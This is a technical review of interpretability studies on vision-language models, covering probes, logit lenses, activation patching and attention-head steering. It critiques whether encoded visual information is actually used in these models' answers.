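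To test the prompt, Fu and colleagues put up to ten trainable vectors in front of it and adjusted them on 1,000 examples of each task, which helped only slightly. They then fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples per task, with the same number of adjustable parameters in each. Tuning the language model gave the largest gains on most tasks and increased attention in the early layers to the marked points.

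Tuning the language model also reduced its bias toward particular answer letters. On semantic correspondence, about 34% of the original model's answers would have had to change for A, B, C and D to appear as often as they should. This figure fell to 8% after tuning the language model but was 39% after tuning the encoder or projector.

If fine-tuning a language model improves its answers, the original fault may still lie elsewhere, since the model can learn to work around poor input. The readouts from the visual tokens make that explanation less likely here. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the visual tokens contained usable information that these language models did not use.

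### Coordinates in scatter plots

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for charts. It separates perceptual failures, where the encoder does not represent the information, from extraction failures, where the encoder does represent it but the language model cannot extract it. The paper's suite, FUGU, has 3,968 questions about 768 simple scatter plots with 1 to 16 points each. Three open models scored between 55% and 69%.

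The researchers trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of a point, such as the red square, and tested them on held-out positions. The probes were 100% accurate on the vision encoders of all three models. In the language model, accuracy stayed fairly high for InternVL3, fell sharply for LLaVA-OneVision, and rose gradually for LLaMA-3.2 without reaching the encoder's level.

The models' own answers followed a similar pattern. When asked to list the coordinates of every point, InternVL3 was nearly perfect even on crowded plots, while LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision fell to about 20%. Inserting the correct coordinates at the start of their reasoning helped both models substantially, so many of their wrong answers likely came from failing to extract the coordinates.

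It doesn't explain all of them. All three models scored 0% at counting 16 points. One of them, InternVL3, could list the coordinates almost perfectly, so its counting errors must arise at a later step. Supplying the correct coordinates made all three models worse at answering questions about overall patterns in 16 to 128 points, such as whether two variables are strongly correlated.

Tartaglini and colleagues also swapped encoder vectors between pairs of plots. At the first layer, swapping only the patches that contained points always changed the answer to match the other plot. In deeper layers, the same swap changed the answer less often because the information had spread to other patches. A readout that uses only an object's own patches can therefore miss part of what the encoder holds.

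Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples raised the models' scores from 54–67% to 78–86%. The researchers suggest that the remaining errors reflect limits of the architecture. However, one would also expect gains of 19 to 24 points from models that mainly lacked the right training.

### The logit lens

Unlike a probe, the logit lens, which the writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labelled examples. It takes a hidden state from any layer and multiplies it by U, the matrix that normally turns the final hidden state into logits:

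z = U h(i, l)

The result is the logits the model would produce if it stopped at layer l. If "red" scores highest at a patch of the cup, the hidden state there already resembles the one the model would use to output "red".

Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to LLaVA's visual tokens. As the tokens passed through the layers, they increasingly matched words for what their image patches show, although LLaVA is never trained to name individual patches.

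Unlike a large probe, the logit lens can't learn the task itself, but it can easily miss information. For example, a middle layer may store colour in a form that only later layers convert into words, so the lens returns unrelated words. The tuned lens reduces this problem by training a correction, A and b, for each layer so that z = U(Ah + b) predicts the model's final output. Neither lens can show a property that has no word, such as the exact outline of an unfamiliar shape.

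Properties without words may also be harder for the models themselves. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that VLMs match nameable things across images much better than unnameable ones, even when probes find enough information for both. Teaching the models made-up names for new shapes closed much of the gap. This may help explain why low-level matching dropped the most in the tests by Fu and colleagues, since a point on a wall or pavement has no name of its own.

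### What survives into the output

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about an image remains at successive stages of three open VLMs. They asked each model questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" and requested a one-word answer. They then trained linear probes on the hidden states, on the tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer, and on the highest final logits.

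For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the best hidden layer identified the colour of the object in question 85% of the time, compared with 12% by chance. A probe on the tuned-lens scores was right 62% of the time, and one on only the final logits for "yes" and "no" was right 14% of the time. But a probe on the final logits for about 70 tokens, roughly as many numbers as the tuned-lens scores, was also right 85% of the time.

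Some of this information comes from the question, which often names the colour and always names the shape. The perfect score for shape is therefore not evidence that the logits hold information from the image. Fedzechkina and colleagues separately analysed the properties that the question did not mention. Probes could still predict these from the logits well above chance, though less accurately than the properties in the question.

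When a model answers "yes", its scores for other words still carry traces of the sphere's large size and metal material, though the answer doesn't need either. Finding information late in the network, even in the output scores, is therefore weak evidence that the answer depends on it. The result also gives outsiders a limited way to probe closed models. Probes given only the top 20 logits, which some companies expose, recovered the colour 37–48% of the time for Qwen3-VL-8B.

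### Depth that the maps leave out

*CueClash* uses computer-generated scenes of simple shapes on a flat floor. Models judge whether a statement about the scene is true, such as "the cube would fit through the gap between the other two objects." For each type of statement, a simple cue in the picture, such as the objects' widths in pixels, gives the right answer exactly half the time, so a model that relies on the cue alone scores 50%.

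The study tracked depth information through two open models by averaging the hidden states of the visual tokens covering each object and training a linear regression to predict the object's position on the floor. For Qwen3-VL-4B, R², the share of the variation in depth that the regression explains, was 0.86 where the visual tokens enter the language model and 0.93 at layer 16. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it was 0.61 at the input and 0.89 at layer 28.

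The models also mapped the scenes from above by listing each object's coordinates. These maps kept only 25% (4B) and 31% (8B) of the true depth-to-width ratio, so the scenes came out much too shallow. The table compares several sources of layout information for the 4B model. The last column shows how often each source gives the right answer to the statements.

| Source | R² for depth | Statements correct (%) |
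|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states, layer 16 | 0.93 | 80.2 |
| Same regression on exact pixel measurements | 0.87 | 87.8 |
| Same regression on the objects' boxes only | 0.86 | 79.5 |
| Map drawn by the model | Not reported | 31.5 |
| Model's own answers | Not reported | 61.8 |

On a flat floor, objects farther away appear higher in the picture and smaller, so a regression can estimate depth from the boxes alone (third row). The probe could therefore reach its R² of 0.86 even if the hidden states encoded only where each object is in the picture. The result shows that this information reaches the language model, but not that the model has computed the layout of the scene.

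The large models Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash judged 76–86% of statements correctly from the pictures and 99–100% when given floor coordinates and exact definitions, so their main difficulty is getting from the picture to the layout. The two small open models, which researchers could examine internally, scored only 53–54% with the same coordinates and definitions. They also fail to reason about a known layout, so a failure to use encoded depth information can't fully explain their errors.

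### What the readout gets that the model doesn't

A trained readout has several advantages over a model that has only a prompt. The *CueClash* probe learned from the true positions of objects in other scenes and received the outline of each object, whereas the model had to find the objects and draw a map without training on the task. The maps scored low partly because the model drew them poorly. Many maps put objects at almost the same depth, and the scoring marks statements wrong when they are too close to call.

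Fu and colleagues didn't train most of their readouts, but they supplied the exact positions of the dots, while the model had to find the dots and their letters in the image. They also chose a suitable calculation for each task, which the model had to work out from the question. Some of the 45-point loss on low-level matching probably comes from these extra steps.

One remedy is to train the model on the same task, as the fine-tuning experiments did. Another is to apply a similar readout directly to the input, without the model. A probe at the position where Qwen3-VL-4B answers was right on 65.8% of the *CueClash* statements where the simple cue misleads, excluding those about which object is closer. The model itself was right on 51.0%. But a separate program that used only pixel measurements scored 65.2%, so the probe's advantage doesn't show that the model had worked out the answer. *Seen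 but Unsaid* (2026) also cites evidence that probes can overstate how much a VLM takes from an image unless researchers also run them with the image removed.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) classify errors rather than comparing average scores. They probe for both the object in question and its correct colour, material or shape, and calculate bounds that allow for the probe's mistakes. They estimate that the needed information was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%.

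These shares apply to questions about common properties, which encoders capture well. MMVP would probably produce more encoder failures, because its pairs are drawn from cases that CLIP encodes poorly. A model may still answer correctly when its encoder is weak. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) restricted how much context the visual features of three CLIP-based models contained, and found that the language model could largely compensate for the missing context.

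## The diagram study: readable signals behind wrong answers

Arrows in diagrams are a good test of whether visual errors begin in the encoder or in the language model, because an arrow is easy to reverse without changing anything else. Early evidence suggested that the errors begin in the encoder. *How Well Do Vision Models Encode Diagram Attributes?* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2024) found that vision models could distinguish node colours, node shapes and edge colours, but had trouble identifying which nodes the edges connect. *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) notes that CLIP's vectors may not contain enough information to show whether an arrow is present or which way it points.

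The same group later reached a different conclusion about newer VLMs. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) argue that the hidden states contain information about arrows that the models fail to use in their answers.

### Five nodes and eleven properties

The researchers drew their own diagrams so that general knowledge would not help a model answer. Each diagram has five nodes connected by solid or dashed arrows. Each node has a letter, one of five shapes and one of eight colours. The questions cover eleven properties of node A, of the edge between A and B, or of the whole diagram. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B, the main model in the study, answered correctly.

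| Property | Chance (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of node A | 12.5 | 95.5 |
| Shape of node A | 20 | 78.4 |
| Arrows pointing to A | 20 | 53.7 |
| Arrows leaving A | 20 | 40.6 |
| Colour of edge AB | 12.5 | 80.6 |
| Style of edge AB (solid or dashed) | 50 | 85.7 |
| Existence of edge AB | 50 | 81.2 |
| Direction of edge AB | 50 | 53.9 |
| Multi-hop path from A to B | 50 | 55.9 |
| Number of nodes labelled A | 20 | 78.7 |
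| Number of edges | 20 | 83.8 |

Qwen3-VL could usually name an edge's colour but could barely tell which way the edge pointed. It did almost as badly on multi-hop paths, where it had to judge whether a chain of arrows led from A to B.

The scores for edge existence and multi-hop paths may be too high. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it contained the right label, and the labels for these two properties were "exist" and "not exist". If this rule was applied literally, it would accept "not exist" when the right answer is "exist", and a model that guessed at random would score 75%. In that case, Qwen3-VL would be even worse at following paths than its scores in the table show.

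### The shortcut and the "absent" class

Yoshida and colleagues trained one linear probe per layer on the image positions, shared across all patches. The training set had 100 diagrams for each possible answer, with random layouts. Within each test set, all the diagrams had the same layout, so they could measure the probe's accuracy at each patch separately.

In pilot runs, the probes for node colour were 100% accurate at the patches covering node A because they had learned to output the colour of whatever patch they received. This always gives the right answer on node A, even if the hidden state contains nothing about which node is A. The researchers found similar shortcuts for all eleven properties, some based on the shape in a patch or its position.

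To prevent this, they added an equal number of training diagrams without the node or edge in question and labelled them "absent". A probe that reports the colour of every patch gets all of these wrong. To do well, a probe has to detect whether node A is in the diagram before it predicts a colour.

A probe could meet this requirement without detecting that its patch belongs to node A. Encoders mix information across patches, so a hidden state on any node may indicate that the diagram contains an A somewhere. The probe could combine that fact with the colour of its own patch and still be right on node A. Its accuracy map would have high scores around node A and low scores elsewhere, much like the maps the researchers obtained. Probes on the words of the question are less open to this shortcut because a word has no colour of its own.

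### Results by layer, patch and word

In the vision encoder, probe accuracy for node properties and for the two counts rose with depth. For the five properties that involve edge AB or a path from A to B, accuracy stayed close to chance throughout. The projector and the language model barely changed these results at the image positions.

The location of the information also varied. For node colour and shape, the patches that gave accurate results were around node A. For the two counts, nearly every patch in the later layers gave results above chance, including patches in the blank background. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the encoder may use background patches to store information about the whole diagram. In LLaVA-1.5, the background patches gave better results than the node patches even for the properties of a single node.

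The researchers trained a separate probe on each word or part of a word in the question at each layer. For most properties, accuracy jumped at the words that name the node or edge. This was true even of edge direction, which could hardly be decoded from the image positions. The language model seems to gather information from several image patches once the question specifies which nodes matter. For multi-hop paths, accuracy was above chance at many layers, but only slightly.

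### Erasing the readable positions

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers overwrote the hidden states at every position where the probe's accuracy exceeded chance. Let S be this set of positions. They replaced each hidden state in S with a mean vector μ and left the others alone:

h′(t) = μ if t is in S, and h(t) otherwise

They then did the same at an equal number of random positions, R, and compared the model's accuracy in the two cases:

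effect = accuracy with S replaced − accuracy with R replaced

In the first version of the experiment, from March 2026, μ was the average of the low-accuracy positions in the same image. The researchers replaced hidden states at the encoder layers that feed the language model. The table shows selected results for Qwen3-VL-8B in per cent. Some of the model's scores without replacement were lower than in the November 2026 revision, the source of the previous table.

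| Property | Positions replaced | Accuracy, none replaced | Accuracy, S replaced | Accuracy, R replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node colour | 19.1 | 91.4 | 11.7 | 83.4 |
| Node shape | 17.3 | 76.6 | 20.4 | 73.6 |
| Edge colour | 16.8 | 57.3 | 32.1 | 53.8 |
| Edge style | 9.4 | 73.5 | 68.1 | 72.3 |
| Edge existence | 3.5 | 69.6 | 69.4 | 68.6 |
| Edge direction | 0.6 | 49.3 | 48.8 | 50.3 |
| Multi-hop path | 9.0 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 57.1 |

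Replacing the readable positions reduced accuracy on node colour and shape to chance, while replacing random ones did little harm. The effect was −53.2 points for node shape and −21.7 for edge colour.

The November revision used the mean over the whole dataset, which carries no information about the individual diagram, and also replaced hidden states inside the language model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the effect at the language model's first layer was −48.2 points for node shape and −25.9 for edge colour. Both effects were close to zero at the last layer, presumably because the answer no longer depended on the image positions. In Gemma-3-4B, the first-layer effects were −25.1 points for node shape and −28.8 for edge colour.

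Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the signals found by the probes contribute to the answers. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because it replaces the entire hidden state rather than just the signal the probe reads. For node shape, the replaced positions cover node A, so the model also loses the node's letter and colour, whereas many of the random positions fall on blank background. The large drops show that the model depends on the hidden states around node A, which would be true whether or not it uses the linear signal. A more precise test would remove only the directions the probe uses from each hidden state.

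### The best of many positions

The accuracy reported for each image layer is the highest at any position, averaged over several layouts:

layer score = mean over layouts of (highest accuracy at any position)

The researchers count a probe as successful if its accuracy exceeds 1/K, where K is the number of possible answers, excluding "absent". But the highest of many scores will exceed chance even when there is no signal.

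Suppose a property has two possible answers and a layout has 200 test diagrams. A probe that guesses at random averages 50% accuracy, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The best of 10 independent positions then averages about 55%, and the best of 100 about 59%. Averaging over layouts doesn't remove this bias, because the best position is chosen separately for each layout. The bias is smaller with more possible answers and more test diagrams. With five answers and 500 diagrams, the best of 100 positions averages 24.5%, against 20% by chance.

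These figures are upper estimates, since neighbouring patches share information. The "absent" class also reduces the bias. Half of the training diagrams lack the target, so a probe with no information will tend to answer "absent", which is always wrong on the test diagrams. Guessing can reach 50% only at positions where the probe can tell that the target is present. In the March version, probes scored above 50% for edge direction at only 0.6% of image positions, while about half would have done so if they had been guessing between the two directions everywhere. The bias for edge direction is therefore probably a few points rather than nine. But the encoder's scores were so close to chance that a few points could account for them.

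The results for the words of the question don't use this layer score, but they cover hundreds of combinations of word and layer, so some values could be high by chance. Chance probably doesn't explain the result for edge direction, because accuracy rises at the words that name the nodes and stays high to the final layer. The result for multi-hop paths is much less convincing because it is only slightly above chance. Its persistence across layers adds little evidence, since each layer only updates the hidden state before it, and a lucky result at one layer is likely to recur at the next.

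The paper's appendices repeat the probing with node A in a different place, larger nodes, seven nodes instead of five, and three other models. When node A moves, the accurate patches move with it, so the signals for node properties are clearly not due to chance. None of these checks measures how high the best position would score without a signal. The researchers could measure this by shuffling the labels and again taking the highest accuracy across positions. They could also choose the best position using half of the test diagrams and report its accuracy on the other half.

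### Flowcharts

Yoshida and colleagues repeated the questions and probes, but not the replacement experiment, on edited flowcharts from an existing dataset. They tested node properties on the node "Return True" and edge properties on its connection to "End". The probes exceeded chance for all ten properties, and this time they did so for the edge properties within the vision encoder. Edge direction and existence were readable from the question's words only in the middle layers.

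The researchers suggest that the higher image resolution, the text labels and the more varied layouts may explain the differences. The way they chose the best position may also have contributed, because a higher resolution produces more patches and therefore more chances of a lucky score. They tested each node or edge property on different versions of a single flowchart, all with the same layout.

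The counting results are even less certain. The probes had to distinguish flowcharts with seven, eight, nine and ten nodes, but the test set had only one base flowchart for each number. The 100 test images per class were versions of that flowchart that differed only in details such as colour. If a probe at some position made the same random guess for every version of a flowchart, it would have a 26% chance of getting at least two of the four flowcharts right, which is an accuracy of 50% or more. With hundreds of positions, some would almost certainly reach that accuracy by luck.

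### When the answers are already at chance

Replacing hidden states can only lower accuracy that is above chance. Qwen3-VL's accuracy on edge direction was already near chance, at 49.3% before the replacement and 48.8% after, as expected whether or not the model used the signal. The November revision acknowledges that the test is uninformative in such cases. This leaves a gap in the argument, because edge direction is the main example of a signal that the model has but doesn't turn into correct answers. The experiment gives evidence that the model uses a signal mainly in cases where it can already answer questions about the property.

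The researchers explain the lack of effect for edge existence the same way, but Qwen3-VL's 81.2% on that property is not close to 50%. The model may use information that a linear probe can't read, as the March version suggested, or the scoring rule may have inflated that score.

Fine-tuning gives better evidence of unused information about edge direction. Training Qwen3-VL's language model on 4,900 diagrams, with the vision encoder unchanged, raised accuracy on edge direction from 53.9% to 70.8%. The encoder's output must therefore have contained information about direction that the original model did not use. Training the encoder as well raised accuracy only slightly further, to 72.7%. The evidence for unused information is much weaker for multi-hop paths, where training the language model alone raised accuracy from 55.9% to 59.1%, while training both parts raised it to 68.0%.

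Some of the improvement on edge direction may come from learning what the answer choices mean. The question was about the direction of the edge between A and B, and the choices were "forward" and "backward". A model might represent the arrow correctly but not link "forward" to an arrow from A to B. Probes and fine-tuned models can learn this convention from the training labels, but the original model had no such labels to learn it from. Asking which node the arrow points to would avoid the problem.

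The models may also have had little training in describing arrows. In LLaVA-1.5's training data, only 161 of 558,128 pre-training texts and 646 of 665,298 instruction texts mention an arrow's direction, according to a count by another language model.

### Workers and excavators

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, the study of building-site hazards, works around both the selection bias and the problem of answers at chance. The study removed the workers from photographs of excavators, then pasted one worker back either near the machine or far from it, producing 355 pairs of images. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, had to judge whether the worker was close enough to be struck, answering only "HAZARD" or "SAFE".

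Qwen answered "HAZARD" for 84.5% of the near images but also for 74.1% of the far ones. InternVL gave this answer for all 710 images. Linear probes distinguished near from far much better than the models' own scores did, with an AUROC of 0.82 versus 0.68 for Qwen and 0.91 versus 0.63 for InternVL. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen near image scores higher than a randomly chosen far one, so 0.5 is chance.

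These probes used the average of all hidden states in a layer, so the author selected the best layer but didn't need to select a position. For Qwen, the choice was among 61 parts of the network. With 355 images of each kind, the best of 61 independent probes would score about 0.55 on average if there were no signal, so selection can't explain a result of 0.82.

The study measured the effect of interventions using the gap between the logits for "HAZARD" and "SAFE". In 73.2% of pairs, InternVL's gap was larger for the near image, although it always gave the same answer. Yoshida and colleagues could use the logit gap between "forward" and "backward" in the same way to look for effects on edge direction.

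The gap also helps explain the false alarms. Adding a worker far from the excavator raised Qwen's gap by 1.48, while moving the worker close raised it by another 0.62. For InternVL, the two increases were 3.26 and 1.03. Both models responded much more to the presence of a worker than to the worker's distance from the machine. With no worker in the picture, Qwen answered "HAZARD" for 11.0% of the scenes, but InternVL still answered it for all of them.

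Interventions inside the models were less informative. In Qwen's late layers, swapping the last token's hidden state between the near and far images reversed the difference between them. This is almost bound to happen because the model produces its answer from that state. Disabling eight attention heads that responded to distance reduced the difference by about 11% but did not reduce the false alarms.

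Another intervention pushed Qwen's last hidden state towards "SAFE", but only when a probe indicated that the worker was far away. At a setting that still caught 77.5% of the near cases, Qwen correctly cleared 57.5% of the far ones. Changing the threshold for a "HAZARD" answer cleared only 35.5% at the same detection rate. The probe's information could therefore improve the answers, but the probe had to be trained with the correct labels. The probe alone was more accurate, averaging 74.6% across near and far images, compared with 67.5% for the corrected model.

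The study's main weakness is that the distance probe failed on unedited photographs. Its AUROC was 0.52 on 70 real violations and 70 safe scenes, although probes for workers and excavators still worked almost perfectly. Real scenes often contain several workers, and human annotators had judged the danger zone instead of measuring distance in the picture.

The probe may also have learned a shortcut from the edited pairs. The original editing procedure put the far worker at the most distant suitable spot, which will often be near the edge of the picture. A probe could then do well by detecting a person near the edge, without relating that person to the excavator. Qwen also raised false alarms on real photographs, where it classified only 8 of the 70 safe scenes as safe. But the study doesn't show that the model had encoded the workers' distance correctly in those photographs.

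## Visual attention heads: testing whether a component is needed

Yoshida and colleagues replaced whole hidden states with an average and learned which positions a model depends on, but not which components. Attention heads are natural components to test because they carry information from the image to the answer. Researchers test them by copying states between two runs of a model, forcing heads to attend to a chosen region, or preventing them from attending to the image. These tests can lead to different conclusions about the same heads.

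### Copying a state from one run to another

Activation patching uses three runs of a model. In the clean run, the model receives the original input, such as a photograph of a brown cow and a question about its colour, and the researcher records the hidden states. In the corrupted run, an altered input makes the model answer wrongly. The third run repeats the corrupted one but replaces one hidden state with the corresponding state from the clean run. If the right answer returns, the clean state carried enough information to restore it.

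Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied the method to BLIP. They measured how much of the answer came back after patching layer L at token T:

Γ(L, T) = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Each p is the probability of the correct answer in one of the three runs. If the clean run gives "brown" a probability of 0.8, the corrupted run 0.2 and the patched run 0.5, then Γ is 0.5, meaning the patch restored half of the probability lost through corruption.

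Palit and colleagues used causal tracing, a variant of activation patching, to study BLIP. They corrupted the input by distorting all 577 of the model's image vectors with random noise, and averaged the results over 200 questions about colour. Only the last of 12 layers had much effect in the part of BLIP that combines the question with the image, while the last three layers mattered most in the part that writes the answer.

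The researchers offered two explanations. BLIP may process image and text separately until the final layers, or the final layers may override whatever the patch restored earlier. The second is plausible because the question encoder uses the image at many layers, so after a patch at an early layer, later layers still receive the noisy image.

### Noise, matched photographs and edited photographs

The amount of noise also affects the result. Palit and colleagues found that too little noise made patching trivial and too much made recovery impossible, so they chose a level in between. They could not explain why more noise did not always do more harm. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that in earlier work on a text-only model, slightly weaker noise would have let the model answer correctly despite the corruption.

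Noise can also produce hidden states unlike any in normal use. A component may then seem important because it reacts to the noise, or unimportant because its usual input is missing. In text, researchers can avoid this by replacing a word with a similar one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) points out that the altered prompt is then an ordinary prompt with its own answer. Researchers can therefore measure the difference between the logits of the two answers.

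*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) extended this idea to images. Its method, NOTICE, pairs photographs that differ in one labelled respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The model chooses between two answers, and the researchers copy internal states from the puppy run into the goat run to see whether "puppy" becomes more likely.

In BLIP, noise made only the last feed-forward layer look important, while the paired photographs made the middle layers look important too. Pairs made with an image generator gave similar results to the real photographs. This is good evidence that Palit and colleagues' late-layer result came partly from the noise. It is weaker evidence that the new map is correct, because the argument for the map rests partly on earlier studies that also found middle layers important.

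Paired photographs usually differ in more than the labelled respect. For example, a puppy and a goat may be standing on different grass. *V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) instead edited a single region of a photograph. GPT-4o proposed a change, such as red to green, then one program outlined the object and another repainted it. *V-SEAM* discarded about 10% of the edits because they had failed or had altered other parts of the picture. It kept only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it.

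In LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, restoring object information had the most effect in roughly layers 5–10, and restoring attributes and relations had the most effect in layers 9–15. Wang and colleagues also replaced each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer. Some heads helped with correct answers, while others made wrong answers more likely. Strengthening the helpful heads and weakening the harmful ones improved accuracy on three question-answering suites.

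Even a careful swap reveals only components that respond to what changed. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden, which cannot reveal components that represent both only as political leaders. Likewise, swapping a puppy for a goat will miss a head that responds the same way to any animal.

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, designed pairs of runs that also show what kind of information a state carries. Each image is a strip of panels containing a shape and a letter, and a typical question is "What is the letter inside the star?" The two runs differ in both image and question, so that the model would answer with a different letter depending on whether the copied state carried a location, a requested shape or a finished answer.

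Copying the hidden state from one run of Qwen3-VL-8B into another, at the position where the model produces its answer, almost never changed the answer up to layer 20. In layers 23–29, the model read the letter from its own image, but from the panel that the other run had selected, so the copied state contained a location. From layer 30 on, the model gave the other run's letter at least 95% of the time.

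### Gaze heads and visual retrieval heads

Qwen3-VL-8B has 1,152 attention heads, and patching each one is slow. A faster approach is to rank heads by how much attention they give to the region a question is about, then intervene on the highest-ranked ones. Two studies from 2026 did this.

In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) used strips of six comic panels and asked about each panel in turn. A head's gaze score is the average share of its attention that goes from the last token of the prompt to the panel in question. They forced the 100 highest-scoring heads to attend to a chosen panel and asked what was happening in the strip. Another model judged which panel the answer described, and that panel was the chosen one 83.1% of the time. When they forced 100 random heads from layers 20–35 instead, the rate was 14.6%, compared with 16.7% expected by chance.

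The effect varied between models. Peak accuracy was 60–83% in the seven models whose vision encoders had been trained together with the language model, but 39% or lower in two LLaVA models and Bunny, whose encoders had been frozen. The random comparison also depended on which heads were sampled. When Gandikota and Bau drew random heads from the half of all heads with the lowest gaze scores, those heads redirected 38.6% of answers.

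Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, asked models to draw a box around an object described in words. They ranked heads by how much attention went from the answer tokens to the object's true location. When they masked the top 20 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy fell to 7.5%, compared with 86.0% when they masked 20 random heads. The model still wrote its boxes in the correct format but put them in the wrong place.

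Masking these "visual retrieval heads" caused large performance drops in all eleven models tested. It also lowered scores on tasks that did not involve boxes. On CV-Bench, Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 87.6% to 68.7%, while masking random heads left it at 87.1%.

Gandikota and Bau therefore claim that the heads they studied can control the answer, while Park and colleagues claim that theirs are needed for it. A set of heads may have either property without the other. For example, forcing heads to attend to a panel can change the answer even if the model normally gets the same information by another route.

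### Twelve rankings of the same heads

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, applied both tests to the same sets of heads. They ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B with a score that covers both earlier methods:

M(head) = average over examples and source tokens of (attention from the source token to the target region)

A head that sends 30% of its attention to the right region on one example and 10% on another scores 0.20. The score depends on three choices, which Kadir and Sonntag combined in every possible way to get 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 rankings:

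- The question is either ordinal ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or referring ("Find the truck.").
- The attention source is the last token of the prompt, the words of the question or the words of the answer.
- The strips consist of comic panels or of COCO photographs.

Gaze heads correspond to ordinal questions and the last token, while visual retrieval heads correspond to referring questions and either the question or the answer. For each ranking, the two researchers took the top 100 heads and counted how many stayed in the top 100 when they changed one choice.

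| What changes | Heads shared out of 100, median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (two random halves of the data) | Not reported | 96–99 |
| Comics or photographs | 84 | 78–91 |
| Type of question | 55 | 35–79 |
| Attention source | 49 | 36–79 |

Two sets of 100 heads chosen at random would share about nine. The rankings are therefore related, but they differ much more than sampling noise would explain.

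Most of the disagreement involves the last token. Measuring attention from the question or the answer instead of the last token kept 36–51 heads, whereas switching between the question and the answer kept 70–79. Changing the type of question also affected the selection of heads far less when attention was measured from the question's words (73–79 shared) than from the last token (35–37). A report of a model's visual heads is therefore incomplete without the position from which the researchers measured attention.

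Other work suggests that the relevant heads depend on the task. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) found that a few heads account for most of the causal effect in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5. The heads that matter most for naming an object are largely different from those that matter most for locating it.

### The steering score

For the steering test, Kadir and Sonntag placed four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and gave the model four lettered answers, one for each cell. They measured the probabilities of the letters directly, so they did not need a judge. To steer a set of heads S towards a region, they added β to the heads' attention scores for image tokens in that region and subtracted β for all other image tokens. A softmax then turned the scores into attention weights. The Contrastive Evidence-Region Steering score (CERS)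 is

CERS(S) = average of [P(c | S steered to the correct cell) − P(c | S steered to a wrong cell)]

where c is the correct letter. If steering to the correct cell gives c a probability of 0.70 and steering to a wrong one gives 0.45, that item contributes 0.25. Any side effect that is the same in both directions cancels out.

Like Gandikota and Bau, they set β to 10,000, an extreme value. Softmax multiplies the weight of each token in the region by e^β, so every steered head puts nearly all its attention on that region, even if it normally attends only to text.

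A smaller β preserves differences between heads. Suppose one head gives 5% of its attention to a cell and 20% to the whole image, while another gives 1% and 4%. With β = 3, the cell's share rises to about 55% for the first head and 17% for the second, whereas with β = 10,000 it rises to 100% for both.

### The necessity score

For the necessity test, the model chose which of four things a photograph from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, shows. The researchers masked the heads by subtracting 10,000 from their attention scores for all image tokens. They repeated this with a mismatched photograph that showed none of the four options. The Necessity Contrast Score (NCS) is

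NCS(S) = (fall in P(c) with the matching photograph) − (fall in P(c) with the mismatched photograph)

One run of the test masked the heads found with referring questions, attention from the question's words, and COCO photographs. For matching photographs, masking lowered P(c) from 0.995 to 0.883, a fall of 0.112. For mismatched photographs, it raised P(c) from 0.217 to 0.230, a rise of 0.013. The NCS is the first fall minus the second, with the rise counted as a negative fall, so it is 0.112 − (−0.013) = 0.125.

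The example shows that "needed" is a matter of degree. With 100 heads cut off from the image, the model still gave the right answer an average probability of 0.88. The mismatched photographs are a poor control for general damage because the model's accuracy on them is already close to chance and can't fall much further.

Kadir and Sonntag addressed the second problem in two ways. They masked sets of heads chosen to cause general damage, such as all heads in three layers or 400 random heads, and none scored above 0.025. They also built a version of the test with a 2 × 2 grid, in which they hid only one cell from the heads:

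NCS_grid(S) = average of [P(c | a wrong cell hidden from S) − P(c | the correct cell hidden from S)]

The hidden area is the same size in both terms, so general damage should cancel out. Greying out the correct cell in the picture itself removes it for every head and gives a maximum of 0.716.

### Necessity separates the rankings, strong steering does not

The table shows the results for the six sets found with COCO photographs. Each random set has the same number of heads in each layer as the set it is compared with, but shares no heads with it.

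| Question and attention source | CERS | CERS, mean of 20 random sets | NCS | NCS on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, last token | 0.159 | 0.092 | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| Ordinal, question | 0.169 | −0.056 | 0.036 | 0.222 |
| Ordinal, answer | 0.073 | 0.025 | 0.038 | 0.268 |
| Referring, last token | −0.132 | 0.257 | −0.002 | 0.007 |
| Referring, question | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.126 | 0.333 |
| Referring, answer | 0.102 | 0.084 | 0.010 | 0.181 |

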